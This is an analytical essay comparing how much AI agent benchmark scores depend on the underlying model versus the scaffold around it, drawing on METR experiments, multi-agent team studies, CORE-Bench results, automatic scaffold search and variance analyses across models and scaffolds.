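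Other limits point the other way. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it left many obvious techniques untried, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. METR concluded that it is "not easy" to raise an agent's capability dramatically after competent post-training, though it also expected substantial headroom to remain. The mix of tasks may also have mattered. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weighted score, and better file-editing tools can't help much with questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

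The comparison also doesn't adjust the gains for cost. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 was presumably a far bigger project than METR's work on scaffolds. The experiment therefore supports the view that changes to the model had improved performance more than changes to the scaffold, but it can't show that an extra dollar would have been better spent on the model.

### Training for work in many steps

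Lee writes that most people had abandoned AutoGPT and BabyAGI by the end of 2023. GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of tasks and sometimes complete a few of them, but after a small early mistake it tended to become more and more confused. He suspects this happened because the model was trained mainly to imitate human text.

Lee gives the example of Stephane Ross, who as a graduate student trained a neural network to play a racing game by copying his own play. Ross rarely drifted off course, so his recordings contained few examples of how to recover, and the network drove well for a few seconds and then left the track. Ross then let the network drive while he supplied the right corrections, and trained it on those. After a few laps of this, it could stay on the track. According to Lee, GPT-4 likewise had too little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and AI companies supplied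 that practice during 2024 by shifting more of their training to reinforcement learning.

The account fits the ARC Evals transcripts, in which agents repeated failing commands and blamed their credentials for a bug in the code. Lee's best evidence that the model was holding developers back is StackBlitz, which tried in early 2024 to build a product that would write a complete app from a single prompt. According to its chief executive, Eric Simons, the models' code was not accurate enough. When the company tested a new generation of models in mid-2024, it decided that the product had become possible and built Bolt.new. The developers already had the idea and the motive, and by their own account they were waiting for a better model.

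This is one executive's recollection, though, and it can't isolate Lee's proposed cause. Besides their training in multi-step work, the new models may have differed from the old ones in data, size and other ways. Simons complained about inaccurate code, which is not quite the same as getting lost halfway through a long task. Differences in training also can't explain why AutoGPT did worse than METR's basic agent, since both ran on the same weights.

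### What remains of the premise

The autonomous agents of 2023 failed partly because the underlying models weren't capable enough, but their scaffolds also made them worse. Whether better scaffolds would have been enough depends on what counts as success. A better scaffold would have made AutoGPT noticeably more useful on METR's tasks. It almost certainly would not have produced the self-running company that Nakajima had in mind, since METR's best agent failed most of a set of moderately easy tasks. But METR tried only a few techniques, so its experiment is weak evidence about the best possible scaffold for GPT-4.

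A more direct way to test whether the model or the scaffold was to blame would be to run the April 2023 AutoGPT, unchanged, with a much later model and compare it with a simple loop using the same model. METR's experiment can't replace this test, because its newest model was the GPT-4 of June 2023. If the old AutoGPT built a decent three-page website that respected the stated privacy policy, the model would have been the main obstacle in 2023. If it kept failing where the simple loop succeeded, more of the blame would belong to the scaffold. Judging by its code, the original BabyAGI would still be unable to save a recipe to a file with any model, and would still run until someone stopped it.

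## Whether more elaborate scaffolding stops helping

In METR's March 2024 experiment, a year of work on scaffolds added 8 points to GPT-4's score, and the true gain could have been close to zero. Since then, AI companies have turned scaffolds into products and put far more work into them. If the argument's second premise is right and gains from scaffolds level off early, these products should do little better than a simple loop around the same model.

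Few experiments improve one scaffold step by step to see whether the gains shrink. Most compare a simpler scaffold with a more elaborate one, and a small gap in performance could mean either that the gains have levelled off or that the elaborate scaffold isn't very good.

### METR's comparison of four scaffolds

In February 2026, METR compared the two scaffolds it uses for most of its measurements with two commercial ones. METR's version of ReAct is about as simple as a scaffold can be. The agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In METR's other scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions in parallel, and several more compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

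OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but its model can start copies of itself to search code or plan the next steps. Both commercial scaffolds have much more elaborate prompts, which include instructions to keep a to-do list. Each company optimised its scaffold for its own models, whereas METR did not optimise ReAct or Triframe for any one family of models.

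METR compared scaffolds by measuring agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate. METR already had figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, it recalculated the horizons on many random samples of the results, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

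The GPT-5 result fits the premise less well than the Opus one, because Triframe is a more elaborate scaffold than Codex. In METR's preliminary runs, GPT-5 also did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. More elaborate scaffolding may have helped GPT-5 and hurt Opus 4.5.

METR checked whether it had put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage. It read transcripts from tasks on which those scaffolds did much worse, found that its scoring code was rejecting some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR reran it with 32 million. In a preliminary measurement, the time horizon barely changed.

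Some of the failures probably reflect a mismatch between the scaffold and the test. Claude Code and Codex are mostly used by people who check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no user to do this. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a nonexistent user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once realised at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR thought that extra prompting, such as discouraging the agents from giving up early, might improve the results moderately.

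METR also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might be much better at using Codex than GPT-5 was, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a lot, since in the example of the 50-step task, a scaffold had to correct half of all errors to double the length of task a model could complete. METR's results are therefore better evidence against an enormous advantage for the commercial scaffolds than against a moderate one, although METR also found no major improvement in its earlier tests with three other models.

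### Adding more agents

Another way to make a scaffold more elaborate is to have several copies of the model work as a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the scaffold joins their outputs. In a centralised team, a coordinator divides up the task and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some discussion between members. The prompts, tools and overall computing budget were the same throughout, so the members of a team had to split the budget that a single agent had to itself.

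Teams of agents raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. On Finance Agent, a set of entry-level analyst tasks, a centralised team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could check regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting objects in Minecraft, an independent team lowered the average from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. A single agent would look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team might assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both pieces of information were available immediately. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average effect was −0.3%.

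Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to predict when teams help. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The expression is zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that score, the regression predicts that extra agents make things worse.

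This threshold is imprecise. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and moving the estimate within that range would shift the threshold from about 0.3 standard deviations below the mean to nearly 0.7 above it. The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, so they are not independent observations. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the −0.236 was no longer statistically significant. The effect of the single agent's score on its own remained significant, and they treat this as support for saturation. But that effect is positive, which means that systems tend to score higher where a single agent already does well. This would be true whether or not teams had diminishing returns.

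They also have more direct evidence. On SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software issues) and Terminal-Bench, the 45% rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though with only 20 tasks for each. They also varied the size of the team. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents and then got worse, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in the debating team. This pattern fits the premise, but it depends partly on the fixed budget, because the number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, leaving each agent less computation for its own reasoning.

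In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service by simulating about 7,950 conversations between customers and an airline, shop or telecom company. They compared a single agent with a centralised team of three, which had a coordinator, an agent with access to the database and a policy adviser. The team scored 28 points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

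Yang and Shi also measured each model's capability on different tasks from the ones where they measured the team's gain over a single agent. This avoids a bias that arises when both measurements use the same scores. If a single agent gets lucky, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down, so plotting the gain against that score produces a downward slope even if teams help all models equally. (This bias could have contributed to the rule's success in 15 of 16 cases.) Yang and Shi found a slope of −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to 0.68, so they could not tell whether teams become less useful as models improve.

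However, the coordinator in their team planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools. When it ordered a change, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it, so some of the 28-point loss may have come from using a badly built team.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) questions many of the reported gains from teams of agents. A team calls the model many times, so comparing it with a single answer mixes up the benefit of cooperation with the benefit of more inference compute. In an audit of nine studies, he found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also produce several answers. In the study by Choi and colleagues, for example, a single answer was right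 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate between five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote over the five agents' initial answers, without any debate, reached 74.7%.

*PACE* also contains a simple model of why debate might stop helping. Suppose each round of debate turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $u$, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability $v$. If a fraction $p$ of the agents are right, the round changes that fraction by

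$$(1-p)\,u - p\,v$$

which is negative when $p > u/(u+v)$. For example, if debate corrected 20% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of right ones, it would help agents that were right less than 67% of the time and harm better ones. The model produces a threshold like the one Kim and colleagues found, but its position depends on $u$ and $v$. There is no reason to expect it to be 45% everywhere.

### A large gap on CORE-Bench

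The best evidence against the premise comes from a Princeton team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in standard scaffolds so that their scores are comparable. In CORE-Bench Hard, one of its benchmarks, an agent receives the code from a published scientific paper and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then ran the same model in Claude Code, where it scored 78%. The team checked this result and described it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025.

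Earlier Claude models had not shown a gap this large.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

(The differences use unrounded scores.) Judging by the scores, the set has 45 tasks, and the leaderboard lists a single run for each entry. The 9-point gap for Opus 4.1 is four tasks, which could easily be luck. The gap for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to luck. Higher spending doesn't explain the Opus 4.5 gap, because the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a cost of $87 for the run in Claude Code and more than $150 for each of the Opus 4.5 runs that scored 42%.

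The choice of scaffold even changed which model scored higher. With CORE-Agent, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below its predecessor, Opus 4.1, but with Claude Code it scored 36 points above Opus 4.1.

The team suggested two explanations but tested neither. The Claude 4.5 models might be better tuned to work in Claude Code, perhaps because they were trained in that scaffold. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped less capable models, might hinder more capable ones.

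The 78% later rose to 95% because of corrections to the benchmark, not a change of scaffold. Carlini had found grading errors, some of which penalised tiny decimal differences or correct solutions that the benchmark's designers had not anticipated. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one that relied on a dataset no longer online. They described regrading only Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so 78% is still the fair figure to compare with CORE-Agent's 42%.

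Epoch AI reports smaller but still substantial gaps on SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI concludes that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, but on CORE-Bench the most capable model gained the most. These figures are maximum gaps and depend heavily on the worst scaffold tested, so on their own they can't show how much a better scaffold would improve on an already good one.

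### Searching for better scaffolds automatically

Since early 2026, researchers have used agents to improve scaffolds with little human help. The goal is to find the scaffold $h$ that maximises the score $B(m, h, c)$ for a fixed model $m$. This comes closer to testing how much scaffolding can raise the score than any comparison of two existing scaffolds.

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to write new scaffolds. Their program keeps a folder for every scaffold it has tried, with the code, the scores and a full record of what the agent did. In each round, Opus 4.6 searches these folders, works out why earlier versions failed, and writes new ones, which the program tests and adds to the collection. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. In a text-classification experiment, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the model could read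 the full records but 34.6% when it could see only the code and scores, and summaries of the records barely helped.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built a more structured loop around GPT-5.4. It starts with a bare scaffold whose only tool runs shell commands, and repeats the following steps:

1. The agent attempts every task at least twice.
2. A second agent reads the records and writes a report on the causes of each success or failure.
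3. A third agent edits the scaffold's files, which cover its prompt, tools, memory and other parts, and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break.
4. After the next round of attempts, the program compares the predictions with the results and reverses edits that did not work.

The editing agent cannot change the tests, switch to another model or increase the reasoning budget, so any gain has to come from the scaffold.

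Both teams tested their methods on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Ten rounds of Lin and colleagues' loop took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lee and colleagues started their search from two scaffolds, one of which was the hand-tuned Terminus-KIRA. With Opus 4.6, they reached 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, they reached 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier scaffold on the leaderboard. Another scaffold, ForgeCode, was listed at 81.8% with Opus 4.6. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from the published code, but if it is correct, their search stopped well short of the best scaffold for that model.

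Lin and colleagues also tested the parts of their final scaffold one at a time, and the results give some direct evidence of diminishing returns. Adding only the new memory to the bare scaffold raised the score by 5.6 points, only the new tools by 3.3, and only the new middleware (code that steps in between the model's actions) by 2.2. The new prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. The three gains sum to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained just 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the complete scaffold scored 53.3%, a difference of only about three tasks. Lin and colleagues think several parts made the agent recheck its work, so combining them used up turns on redundant checks.

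Both teams improved their scaffolds and measured the results on the same 89 tasks, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on new tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They also argued that a fair comparison should give the original scaffold several attempts at each task, because searching for a scaffold involves many attempts. They ran a version of Lin and colleagues' loop on a corrected edition of the benchmark, giving each method five attempts or five rounds. The table shows averages over Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

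| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Best of five attempts in the original scaffold | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt after five rounds of improving the scaffold | 67.4% | 69.7% |

In the first column of results, the model had to judge its own work. Choosing among five attempts helped, but revising the scaffold did not, and the revisions lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. In the other column, tests guided the revisions and identified a successful attempt if there was one. The 82.0% is therefore hard to achieve in practice, since users rarely have a ready-made test for their work. Making five attempts also costs five times as much on every future task, whereas a developer pays for improving a scaffold once. A gain of 2 points might still be worth having for a scaffold that will run millions of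 times. But the experiment suggests that part of the apparent benefit of better scaffolding comes from extra inference compute.

Wang and colleagues found larger gains in games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, adapting the scaffold to each game improved results by 80% relative to repeated attempts in a fixed scaffold with the same budget. On EdgeBench, another set of games, the improvement was 11%. They chose games because these were hard enough to leave room for improvement, had unfamiliar rules and gave detailed feedback along the way.

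### Transfer to other models and tasks

A scaffold that helps only on the tasks used to optimise it may contain little more than hints about those tasks. Lin and colleagues froze their final scaffold and ran it with other models on Terminal-Bench 2. It raised the score of DeepSeek-v4-flash from 51.7% to 61.8%, of Qwen-3.6-plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and of Gemini-3.1-flash-lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. GPT-5.4 itself gained only 2.3 points at two reasoning settings other than the one used in the search.

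Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the scaffold contains general engineering experience. But the new models were attempting the same 89 tasks, so hints about those tasks would have helped them too. On SWE-bench Verified, which is a better test, the optimised scaffold solved 75.6% of the 500 issues and the bare scaffold solved 75.2%, a difference of two issues. The optimised scaffold also used 12% fewer tokens. Two other automatic methods, which mainly changed the text in the prompt, did slightly worse than the bare scaffold.

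The scaffolds of Lee and colleagues transferred somewhat better. Their text-classification scaffold scored 7.7 points higher than the best earlier design on new examples from the three datasets used in the search, and 2.9 points higher on nine other datasets. They also optimised a scaffold that helps a model with olympiad mathematics by looking up similar solved problems. On 200 new problems, it raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Most of that gain came from looking up solved problems at all, since an ordinary keyword search scored only 1.3 points lower. Wang and colleagues, however, found that improvements generalised poorly when they split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into separate tasks for searching and testing.

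### Repairing a poor scaffold and improving a competent one

One way to reconcile these results is that a poor or badly matched scaffold lowers performance a lot, while improving a simple scaffold that already works raises it much less. The table lists some of the changes in order of size.

| Model | Change of scaffold | Points gained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Hand-tuned scaffold to automatically improved one | 1.7 | Lee and colleagues |
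| GPT-5.4 | Bare loop to automatically improved scaffold | 7.3 | Lin and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenCode to bare loop | 22.5 | Lin and colleagues |
| Nine models, on Finance Agent | Single agent to centralised team | 28.2 | Kim and colleagues |
| Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 35.6 | *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* |

The results on Terminal-Bench 2 fit this explanation best. Lin and colleagues' bare loop, with its single tool, scored 69.7% before any optimisation, while OpenCode, a full-featured open-source scaffold, scored 47.2% and Codex scored 71.9%. The bare loop's 22.5-point lead over OpenCode was about three times the gain from the ten rounds of optimisation that followed. Two METR findings also fit. ReAct tied with Claude Code, and in 2024 a LangChain agent performed very poorly until METR replaced the code that ran the agent's commands.

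The explanation risks being circular, though, if "poor" just means "scored badly". METR could point to a specific fault in the LangChain agent, and Yang and Shi could in their customer service team, but no such fault is known in OpenCode. CORE-Agent is a harder case because in December 2025 it held the best score on its benchmark with any model except Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Nobody had good reason to call it a poor scaffold until a new model did badly in it.

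The Finance Agent result does not fit the premise. Kim and colleagues' single agent had the same tools and prompts as the teams and no obvious fault, yet a team with a coordinator and helpers scored 28 points higher. The small token budget may be part of the reason. Their systems used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, while METR allowed millions, and a single agent with millions of tokens might have had time to research every part of the question itself. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 don't fit either, since Wang and colleagues say they started from well-engineered scaffolds. In both cases the simple scaffold left much room for improvement, which suggests that the premise holds mainly for familiar kinds of work, such as coding, where the agent has a large token budget and the model already does well.

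Even there, how small the remaining gains look depends on how they are measured. Going from 69.7% to 77.0% is an improvement of 7.3 points, but it also eliminates about a quarter of the failures, which might matter more to a user who has to clean up after each one.

The CORE-Bench results also show that it is risky to extrapolate from any one model. With Opus 4.5, switching from CORE-Agent to another scaffold raised the score by 36 points. Had CORE-Agent's developers spent months refining it for Opus 4.1 and seen the gains shrink, they could have wrongly concluded that scaffolding could add little more.

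## How much of the variation in agent scores comes from the model

Changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points, but METR found hardly any difference between ReAct and Claude Code. Single comparisons like these are not enough to establish whether differences in scores come *mainly* from the base model, as the argument's third premise claims. That requires testing several models in several scaffolds. Four studies from 2026 did this, and their results conflict.

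### Four studies

The largest is *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. Harbor is a software library for running agents in isolated environments. The team used it to test eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. Every model ran in two scaffolds. One was Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that accepts any company's models, and the other was the company's own product (Gemini CLI, Codex or Claude Code). The team then fitted the equation

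$$s = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + u_b + \varepsilon$$

where $s$ is an agent's score on benchmark $b$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $\mu$ is a baseline score, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_h$ are the effects of the model and the scaffold, $u_b$ is how easy the benchmark is, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out 0.451 above the weakest, GPT-5-nano. The strongest scaffold, Codex, came out only 0.087 above the weakest, Terminus-2. The range of model effects was therefore 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects.

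Zhang and colleagues did nearly the reverse, choosing three models with almost identical scores on a coding leaderboard (44.6, 45.3 and 45.4) and building three deliberately different scaffolds. The minimal scaffold appends every step to the prompt, includes long tool descriptions, and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one summarises older steps, retrieves the relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failures. The full one also has the model verify each step, checks for repeated actions, and can roll the agent back to an earlier state. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted the same 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified twice, with at most 50 steps per attempt.

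| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of each model's three scores across scaffolds, which averaged 18.48 squared points. They also calculated the variance across models for each scaffold, which averaged 2.37 squared points. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

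The other two studies reanalysed public leaderboards. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes each agent's cost and score. They concluded that, at a given price, scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrowed a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. They gave every model an ability $\theta_m$, every scaffold an ability $\theta_s$ and every task a difficulty $\beta_j$, and chose the values that best fit the record of which agents solved which tasks:

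$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 73%. Model abilities ranged from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scaffold abilities ranged from −3.0 to 1.5. The range for models was about twice as wide.

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Tasks | Adjusts for cost? | Result |
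|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8, from small and cheap to frontier | Terminus-2, plus each company's own | 6,627, from 54 benchmarks | No | Range of model effects 5.2 times that of scaffold effects |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, closely matched | 3, from minimal to full | 100 software issues | No, but same step limit | Variance across scaffolds 7.8 times that across models |
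| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 | One generalist, and mostly one specialist per benchmark | 8 agent benchmarks | Yes | Scaffolds explain more than models |
| Ge and colleagues | 74, from GPT-3.5 onwards | 72, of which 46 appear once | 4 coding benchmarks | No | Range of model abilities about twice that of scaffold abilities |

The first two results conflict more than the figures of 5.2 and 7.8 suggest. The Harbor team's 5.2 is a ratio of ranges, while Zhang and colleagues' 7.8 is a ratio of variances, which square the differences. Based on the effects the Harbor team published, models account for about 16 times as much variance as scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues' figures for models and scaffolds both include the interaction between the two. Separating it out leaves 87.5% of the variance in their grid for scaffolds, 3% for models and 9.5% for the interaction, so scaffolds account for about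 30 times as much variance as models.

### Weak models widen the range

Most of this conflict comes from the choice of models, since the model's share of the variance depends on how much the sampled models differ. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, GPT-5-nano, a very small model, accounts for nearly half of the range of model effects. Without it, the range would be 0.237, or 2.7 times the scaffolds' range of 0.087. The three frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, span only 0.106, hardly more than the scaffolds.

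The Harbor team found the same thing in a second experiment. They selected 82 hard tasks from the 54 benchmarks, checked them for errors, and tested nine newer models on them in two scaffolds each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each ran in Terminus-2 and in its own company's product. The other six, including GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, ran in Terminus-2 and Claude Code.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Product scaffold |
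|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 2.4% | 2.4% |

If one treats the products as a single scaffold, the model accounts for 93% of the variance in this table, the scaffold for 1% and the interaction for 6%. For the top three models alone, the shares are 73%, 22% and 5%. The scaffold's share rises partly because these three models' scores are closer together and partly because the product scaffolds helped them but mostly didn't help the rest. However, each agent attempted each task only once, and even GPT-5.5's gain of 8.5 points is a difference of only seven tasks.

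In Ge and colleagues' data, the 15 strongest models span about 2.0 units of ability. The scaffolds span 2.6 units even without the worst one, an early design that retrieves relevant files and puts them in the prompt. So someone choosing among the best models could reasonably care more about the scaffold, while someone comparing GPT-3.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro should care more about the model.

Zhang and colleagues would accept much of this. They limit their thesis to long tasks and to "comparable frontier models", and say that an experiment could refute it by finding that scores vary more between such models than between scaffolds. But they admit that they have no firm definition of "comparable", and they judged it from a leaderboard whose scores depend on scaffolds. Without an independent definition, a defender of the thesis could dismiss any contrary result by saying that the models were not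 comparable.

### Weak scaffolds do too

Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold is a weak baseline that even accepts an empty patch, meaning no change to the code, as a finished solution. Comparing only the improved and full scaffolds lowers the variance between scaffolds from 7.8 to about 3.3 times the variance between models, so scaffolds still account for more of the variation than models do.

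The count of ranking reversals is less robust. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds give nine comparisons in which two models could swap places, and they did in six. Three of those six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. In the clearest case, GLM-5.1 trailed GPT-5.4 by 2.5 points in the minimal scaffold and led by 2 in the full one. Repeated runs of the same agent never differed by more than one point, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain that swap, but it might disappear with a different sample of 100 issues.

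The comparisons on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard depend heavily on its generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action, even a web search, by writing Python code. Zhang and colleagues quote the leaderboard's results on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software issues, and 34% in the generalist one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. GPT-5's score therefore changed by 34 points, whereas Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved it by at most 11 points on the full benchmark. The larger change could come from the smaller set of tasks, but it probably comes largely from including a scaffold that suits this work badly. Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 22 points in both scaffolds, so a scaffold can change scores a great deal without affecting the comparison between models.

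Gundlach and colleagues note that if their baseline had been a scaffold without tools, many of the others would have looked amazing by comparison. Their results therefore measure how much specialist scaffolds improve on their generalist baseline, and provide little evidence of how much better the next good scaffold would be.

Harbor's experiment has the opposite limitation. Three of its four scaffolds are polished products and the fourth is a working general-purpose agent, so it leaves out the badly built scaffolds that people do use. It also averages each scaffold's effect over 54 benchmarks, which may hide gains and losses that cancel out. When the team looked for common patterns in the full table of scores, the strongest pattern, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for 67.1% of the variance. The second accounted for 10.1% and separated every agent in Terminus-2 from every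 agent in a company's own scaffold. The scaffolds therefore seem to change which benchmarks an agent does well on, and an average over all the benchmarks would miss some of that.

### What the control for cost does

Gundlach and colleagues' result came from a regression, and they built it up in stages. They first transformed each score $p$ into

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

because a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. On the transformed scale, going from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. They then predicted the transformed score from two things, the logarithm of what the run cost and which benchmark it was on. These explained about 52% of the variance, after an adjustment for the number of variables. Finally, they added either the identity of the model or the identity of the scaffold and checked which raised this figure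 more. The scaffold did. Adding both, in either order, led to similar results.

Because the regression enters price first, it attributes to price any variation in scores that price and the model could both explain. Suppose that across the whole dataset, runs that cost ten times as much tend to score 15 points higher. If a large model costs ten times as much to run as a small one and scores 20 points higher, the regression attributes 15 of those points to price and leaves only five for the model's identity to explain. But the large model may cost more because it is better. The regression also attributes part of a scaffold's effect to price when the scaffold raises scores by spending more, but two scaffolds can also differ greatly in cost with the same model.

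On Harbor's 82 hard tasks, GLM 5.2 scored 8.5% in Claude Code for $205 and 9.8% in Terminus-2 for $52. The choice of scaffold hardly affected the score here, but Terminus-2 cost about a quarter as much, though the Harbor team warns that poor caching may have inflated the Claude Code bill. Gundlach and colleagues found cases where a specialist scaffold matched the generalist's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They equate this to roughly two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance tends to fall about tenfold per year.

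Both comparisons are legitimate, but they suit different questions. Adjusting for price is right for a company deciding what to run on a fixed budget. But the third premise is about scores, and the forecast is about when some developer could train a sufficiently capable model, even one that is expensive to run. For those questions, adjusting for price removes part of the advantage being measured.

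Zhang and colleagues didn't make the adjustment, so it can't explain their result. Their better scaffolds also didn't simply use more inference compute, since all three models used fewer tokens in the full scaffold than in the minimal one. GPT-5.4's total fell from 18.9 million tokens to 10.0 million, and its cost fell from $34 to $23, but the other two models cost more in the full scaffold.

Differences in inference compute may, however, have distorted Harbor's comparison of models. The team ran each model at its default reasoning effort, which was medium for GPT-5.4 and high for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the apparent difference between these models could come from how long each one reasoned.

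### Scaffolds that appear in only one place

Suppose every agent on one benchmark used scaffold X and scored about 20%, and every agent on another used scaffold Y and scored about 60%. These scores would not show whether Y is the better scaffold or the second benchmark is easier. This problem is common on leaderboards because people usually build a scaffold for one benchmark and enter it only there.

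The Holistic Agent Leaderboard avoids the problem with its generalist scaffold, which ran on many benchmarks. After the regression accounts for benchmark difficulty, a specialist scaffold's effect is roughly its lead over the generalist on the specialist's benchmark. But this gives scaffolds an advantage over models in explaining variance, because a specialist's effect only has to fit one benchmark, while a model's single effect has to fit every benchmark it ran on. If a model is good at science and bad at browsing, its single effect can't capture either fact. Gundlach and colleagues also note that the specialists may be overfitted to their benchmarks, so a large lead on one might not carry over to other work.

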